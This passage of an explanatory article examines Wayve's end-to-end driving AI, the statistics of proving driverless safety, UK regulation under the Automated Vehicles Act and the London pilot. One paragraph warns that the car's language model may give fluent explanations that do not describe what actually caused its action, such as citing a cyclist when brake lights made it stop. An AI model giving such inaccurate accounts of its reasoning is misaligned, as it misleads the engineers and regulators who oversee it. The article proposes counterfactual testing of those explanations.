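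One of Kendall's customers isn't fully persuaded. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but said it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". His team is examining it closely before Nissan puts it into the Elgrand people carrier in Japan by March 2028.

Kendall and Akashi could both be right. After a crash, a carmaker needs to know what went wrong, whether a fix works, and whether the fix has broken anything else, but it doesn't need the line of code responsible. In hand-written software, an engineer can often change one threshold and work out what depends on it. Retraining a network can alter its behaviour everywhere, so the only way to find new faults is to test for them. Kendall lists finding such regressions quickly among the research problems he most wants to solve. Waymo has the same problem because it also relies on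 large networks.

Kendall's most distinctive safety proposal is to have people question the model in words, as LINGO allows. But a model can learn to produce sensible explanations that don't describe what determined its action. For example, if the car stops, its explanation may mention a cyclist when it actually stopped because of the brake lights of the car in front.

Engineers could check the car's explanation by recreating the scene in a world model, removing the cyclist and seeing whether the car still stops. If it does, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. Repeating this over thousands of scenes would give an error rate for the explanations, which would be far more useful to Nissan than a fluent conversation with the car.

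### How many miles would prove it?

Kendall names measurement as a key area for progress, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a self-driving system causes or suffers deaths at an average rate of *r* per mile, independently of one another. The chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a developer needs enough death-free miles to push that chance down to 5%:

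e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, popularised this calculation in 2016. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives about 275 million miles. The 2025 rate was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), so the result would be almost the same.

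Great Britain is a harder test because its roads are safer. *Highways*, a trade magazine, reported 1,538 deaths and 29,918 people killed or seriously injured in 2025. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain* put motor traffic that year at 342.6 billion miles, which works out to 4.5 deaths per billion miles. This is close to the official 2024 rate of 4.7 in the department's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report*.

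| Human benchmark | Rate per billion miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths, rate used in 2016 | 10.9 | 275 million |
| US deaths, 2025 | 11.0 | 273 million |
| British deaths, 2025 | 4.5 | 670 million |
| British deaths and serious injuries, 2025 | 87 | 34 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 30 years to cover 670 million miles. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to more than a billion miles, even if someone else caused it. At a generous average of 30 miles an hour, Wayve's 10,000 hours of driving on its world tour would come to 300,000 miles, less than a two-thousandth of the British figure.

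Waymo relies mainly on injuries because they are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can produce useful evidence sooner, as the last row of the table shows. The row is only a rough guide, since one crash can injure several people, and no fleet should expect to go 34 million miles without a serious injury when other people can drive into it. In practice, a developer compares its injury rate with that of human drivers, as Waymo does. This assumes that fewer injuries will mean fewer deaths, which is likely but not certain, because a rare, catastrophic mistake might barely show up in the injury figures.

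Kendall's plan to sell through carmakers would quickly solve the shortage of miles. A million cars, each covering 20 miles a day under Wayve's control, would pass 670 million miles in about five weeks. However, people will supervise the driving in those first cars, so their record won't show what happens without a supervising driver. Wayve also updates its large models every month, and strictly speaking, miles driven by an old model prove nothing about its replacement.

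Simulation is the obvious way to fill the gap, since some situations remain too rare or dangerous to record even with hundreds of petabytes of real driving, as Ingenia reported. What it can contribute is easier to see if the overall crash rate is written as a sum over types of situation:

crash rate = Σᵢ (how often situation i occurs) × (chance of a crash in situation i)

A good simulator can estimate the second factor. It can simulate a child behind the same parked van 10,000 times in different weather, and run last month's model and this month's through identical scenes. It can't measure how often children run out from behind vans, which takes real-world data. It is also limited by its underlying world model, which has little basis for simulating events absent from its recordings and may predict people's reactions wrongly.

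Kendall says that a perfect simulator would amount to solving self-driving, and vice versa. He cites AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat champions at the board game Go. But the rules of Go describe the game completely, whereas a driving simulator has to learn how people behave. If Kendall is right, simulation will be least trustworthy while self-driving remains unsolved, which is when Wayve needs it for a safety case. Engineers can still gain some trust in an imperfect simulator by checking its predictions, such as how often cars brake hard at a particular junction.

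University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a three-step framework, which Wayve helped develop, for finding gaps in the data. Developers first check whether their training and test data cover every condition the car might meet, including ones outside its intended use. For example, a car that isn't designed for snow still needs snowy scenes in its data if it will operate in London. Developers then check whether the data reflect how often each condition occurs, and finally justify any gaps. The framework addresses both the missing situations and the frequencies in the sum above. But good data don't guarantee good driving, and much depends on how strictly a regulator judges the justifications.

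Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick professor who presented the framework to a United Nations working party, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop and deploy than traditional ones. But he said, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." His group has worked with Wayve, though if that had biased him, one would expect a more favorable verdict.

Phil Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, is more cautious about timing. He regards Wayve's way of handling unusual situations as one of several that might succeed. He expects that deploying driverless systems safely across the United States will take at least a decade and most likely require new innovations. Kendall also believes physical AI needs more breakthroughs. Because Koopman's forecast is about the whole country, driverless taxis could still spread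 through many more cities under it long before anyone has enough evidence about icy rural roads, where there are few cars and the miles add up slowly.

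## What role does Kendall see for the United Kingdom and its regulation?

A government has to decide when Wayve's evidence is good enough to let the human leave the driver's seat. Kendall has spent years pressing Britain to set up a way to make that decision. He has also told both Houses of Parliament what he thinks the country does well and badly for companies like his.

### Outside the "thought bubble"

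Kendall credits Cambridge with the research that led to Wayve and the friends who helped him start it. He told SoftBank Vision Fund that being outside Silicon Valley's "thought bubble" made it easier to be contrarian, and that Britain's permissive rules for road tests had been "an accelerant". He could also use London's difficult streets, with their roundabouts, fog, jaywalkers and mounted police, whereas Waymo had begun its driverless tests in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of wide, well-marked roads. Kendall reasoned that most other places would be easier for a system that had mastered central London.

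That makes sense for a system that learns from varied data, but it also meant a longer wait for a product. By October 2022 Waymo was carrying passengers around Phoenix with nobody in the front seat, while Wayve's cars still needed a safety driver. Kendall had tried Waymo's service and called it "remarkable" when he gave evidence to the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Self-driving vehicles* (2022) inquiry.

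Kendall's evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Scaling up* (2024) inquiry also seems to weaken the thought-bubble argument. He said most of what he had learned from mentors came from Silicon Valley, and that he hadn't known what venture capital was until he spent six months of his doctorate at Skydio, a Californian drone company. Distance from Silicon Valley may help a founder choose an unusual method but make it harder to build a business on it. On whether Britain leads the world at growing such businesses, he said, "No, not yet."

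### What he wants from ministers

Kendall most wants Britain to attract people who have already taken a product to market. Wayve had little trouble with visas but more with pay. Start-ups pay staff partly in share options, and Britain's main tax-favoured option scheme excluded companies with more than 250 employees and set a ten-year limit. Wayve had about 400 employees, and Kendall said companies like his often take more than ten years to mature. He said some of the limits were a hundred times too low.

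In its November 2025 Budget, the government raised the staff limit to 500, the limit on a company's assets from £30 million to £120 million, and the time limit to 15 years. The scheme still excludes Wayve, which has about 1,000 employees. There is a fair case for excluding it, since the scheme exists to help small companies compete with large ones for staff.

On capital, he asked the Lords for stability. The government had cut research tax credits and then changed them again a month later, changing Wayve's cash flow by tens of millions of pounds a year. An official review of foreign investment had delayed his funding by three or four months, though he thought the review was probably sensible. He called the company grants from Innovate UK, a state funding agency, "severely broken" because winners seemed to be chosen largely at random. On computing, he said only that Britain has "really big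 gaps in infrastructure, compute and power".

Kendall's most specific request was for help abroad. He wanted British officials to introduce Wayve to regulators in countries such as Germany, and to agree a position with British companies before United Nations meetings on vehicle rules. He said Germany and Japan do this, whereas Wayve learns Britain's position in the meeting. Such help may matter more to Wayve, which sells to carmakers, than anything the government does at home. Britain buys only about two million of the 90 million new cars sold each year, while a common UN rule can give access to dozens of countries at once.

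### A missed deadline

In 2022 Kendall told MPs that they had to pass a self-driving law in that session of Parliament. Otherwise, he warned, Britain would probably miss the government's 2025 target and companies would develop the technology abroad. Ministers had promised early deployments by 2025, according to *Self-driving vehicles*, a later report by a UK parliamentary committee.

Parliament missed his deadline and passed the Automated Vehicles Act in the following session, in May 2024. That month Wayve announced that it had raised $1.05 billion, and it kept its headquarters in London. His warning was therefore too strong in Wayve's case, although the bill's progress may have reassured investors. Kendall told the Lords that the Act had made it easier for investors to back the company in Britain.

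When an MP asked Kendall whether the technology could already do more than regulation allowed, he said no, and he called claims that self-driving was a year away "misleading". He still wanted the law early because investors need certainty long before there is a product. He also argued that, without a legal definition of safety, less careful companies could deploy cars that Wayve would consider unsafe. That is a good argument for regulation, and it also suits companies that can afford an approval process.

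Kendall is fairly friendly to regulation in general. He told Arm that in fields such as driving, medicine and education, regulators already understand the risks and have rules to build on, whereas general-purpose AI poses a "hard question". He said Wayve had helped the government write the 2024 Act. He added that governments should put their rules into practice faster, but that the intelligence is still the part that takes longest. He told the Lords that Britain's policy of regulating AI sector by sector was "spot on" and asked ministers not to change it.

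Sector rules work well when a product has one use. A transport regulator can test whether a car brakes in time without taking a position on AI in general. But Kendall also hopes to supply the intelligence for machines in factories, hospitals and homes. If one base model ran all of them, a single flaw could appear in several sectors, and no sector's regulator would be responsible for the model itself. As Wayve becomes more successful, Kendall will find it harder to leave the question of general-purpose AI to others.

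### What the Act requires

To be authorised under the Act, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road ready to step in. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles that explains what "safely" means, and must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government's self-driving unit, consulted on a draft of the statement until 9 September 2026.

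"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting. Suppose careful drivers have half as many injury crashes per mile as drivers overall. A system with 40% fewer crashes than the average would still have 20% more than a careful driver. Nobody publishes a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so whether a system meets the standard depends heavily on how regulators estimate that rate.

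The Act also settles who answers for the driving. Each authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer, which is responsible to the regulator for how it drives. The Act then distinguishes two kinds of journey:

- **With a user in charge**, a person sits in the driving seat and may have to take over when the car asks. While the system is driving, that person is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.
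- **With no user in charge**, everyone aboard is a passenger, and a licensed operator oversees the journey and deals with problems such as breakdowns.

Regulators can fine a company or suspend its authorisation, and a company that hides safety information from them may be committing a crime. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer compensates crash victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

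Kendall told MPs that the part of the plan that most excited him was its distinction between the two kinds of journey. He hoped it would help the public tell driver assistance from self-driving and know what to trust. His company, Wayve, has not always made that difference clear in its publicity. It headlined its London launch "First-Ever Autonomous Rides in the UK" and put the word "supervised" in the text below. Herbert (2026), in *Driverless robotaxis hit the streets of London*, went further and told France 24 readers that "driverless cabs" were now available.

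The full Act should take effect in the second half of 2027, according to International Fleet World's *Self-driving vehicle trials to start on UK roads from spring 2026*. It will let people buy and use their own self-driving cars, Fortune (2025) reported. In June 2025 the government brought forward one part, a permit scheme for small taxi and bus services, by a year to spring 2026. Kendall said the decision made Britain "a leading destination" for self-driving technology, according to Traffic Technology Today. The new date was still later than the 2025 deployments ministers had promised in 2022.

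### Fifteen cars with drivers

Zenzic reported that Uber and Wayve agreed that same month to run a London pilot, which Heidi Alexander, the Transport Secretary, called "a fantastic vote of confidence". The rides began on 3 September 2026. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial. More than 140,000 Londoners had already opted in through Uber's app, the companies told Lewis (2026) for *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*. If all 15 cars drove 150 miles a day, they would cover about 820,000 miles in the year, which is far too few to prove much about safety.

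For the service, Wayve and Uber used the older private hire rules rather than the new permits, which became available on 15 May and expressly allow trials without a safety driver. Popa explained that under the private hire rules, the person at the wheel is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives.

If the licence is the only reason for the driver, Kendall looks wrong to call intelligence the main obstacle, but the choice of licensing route can be read either way. A company confident that its cars could drive alone would have good reason to seek a permit for driverless service, but the permit is slow to get. The national government issues it, and in London needs TfL's consent to do so. techUK (2026), a trade association, said in July that pilot applications were awaiting TfL's approval. Popa found that by early September no operator had completed even the first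 stage of the process in London.

Waymo announced in 2025 that it planned to carry passengers in London in 2026, but it needs the same permit to do so without drivers. Herbert called Wayve's launch a setback for Waymo and its Chinese rival, Baidu. If so, the setback is small, because Wayve's lead is in carrying passengers with a driver aboard. No European city had a fully driverless passenger service by October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent, but had given no date.

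The committee wants the government to give TfL the power over permits, and it was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London. Kendall's case for training in London gives this doubt some support, because if the city is unusually hard to drive in, a good record in Phoenix is weaker evidence of safety there.

Some of the committee's other findings raise doubts about what Kendall told MPs in 2022. He said the technology could "massively improve" the experience of disabled people on the streets and lead to fewer vehicles, since cars sit parked about 96% of the time. The committee found that the cars on trial cannot take wheelchairs, and that operators plan to remove the driver who might have helped a disabled passenger. It also worried about congestion. A shared car saves parking space but adds traffic whenever it drives empty to its next passenger, so traffic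 could increase even if the total number of cars fell.

### £42 billion and 38,000 jobs

To promote a faster timetable, the government said in its June 2025 press release *Driving innovation* that the industry could create 38,000 jobs and add £42 billion to the economy by 2035. The forecast predates that timetable, as Kendall had quoted the government's estimate of a "£40 billion opportunity by 2035" to MPs in 2022.

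The figure appears to come from a market forecast by the Connected Places Catapult, a state-backed innovation centre. Its central scenario assumed that about 40% of new cars sold in Britain in 2035 would have self-driving features, and it estimated the size of the market that year. Sales do not necessarily add an equal amount to growth, because the money may go on imported parts or replace spending on ordinary cars. There also seems to be a problem with the numbers, because if £42 billion is an annual figure, it comes to £1.1 million for each new job, more than ten times what an average British worker produces in a year.

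The 38,000 jobs also need to be weighed against those that may disappear. London alone has about 100,000 licensed private hire drivers, and those who spoke to the London Assembly committee were "desperately worried" about their livelihoods.

Kendall makes a similar promise about industry. When Wayve signed an agreement with the government in 2026, he said stronger domestic capabilities would "anchor high-value manufacturing in the UK" and create thousands of skilled jobs in the supply chain (Lancefield, 2026, *Wayve agrees deal with UK government to boost self-driving car tech*). But carmakers, not Wayve, decide where to build the cars, and the Ford Mustang Mach-Es in Wayve's London service come from Mexico.

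### British base, foreign owners

Most of Wayve's capital has come from Japan and the United States, as Kendall told the Lords. Japan's SoftBank led the 2024 round, which Microsoft and Nvidia joined. The first announced consumer launch is Nissan's, in Japan. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, citing Reuters, reported that Wayve has important bases in Tokyo, Stuttgart and Vancouver. *Wayve Vehicles Spotted in Sunnyvale* (Herger, 2026) includes footage of the company's cars near its Californian premises.

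The Lords committee that heard Kendall later warned that Britain could become an "incubator economy", one that starts technology companies and then loses them (Mann, 2025, *UK Lords call for AI, tech start-up 'ambition'*). Even when a British fund invests in these companies, much of the profit can go abroad. James Wise, a partner at Balderton Capital, a London fund that backed Wayve early, told the same hearing that most of Balderton's money comes from abroad and that the profits from successful British start-ups probably go to "Canadian firemen and German librarians".

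Kendall told the Lords that he was under no pressure to relocate and thought of Wayve as a global organisation. This is reasonable, because the largest carmakers are in Japan, Germany and the United States, and a supplier has to put engineers near its customers. Such a company can still keep its base in Britain. Arm designs chips in Cambridge for manufacturers around the world, although SoftBank owns most of it and its shares trade in New York. DeepMind also kept its main research base in London after Google bought it in 2014. Wise thought that many of its former staff might now work at Wayve, and doubted that DeepMind could have trained so many without Google's money.

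These examples are good evidence that Britain can keep research jobs and skills under foreign ownership, though it keeps less of the profit and has less say over where a company puts its next project. Wayve's next project is robotics. If the company builds its robotics team mainly in California, Britain will have paid for much of the early research and training but may gain little from the industry that follows.
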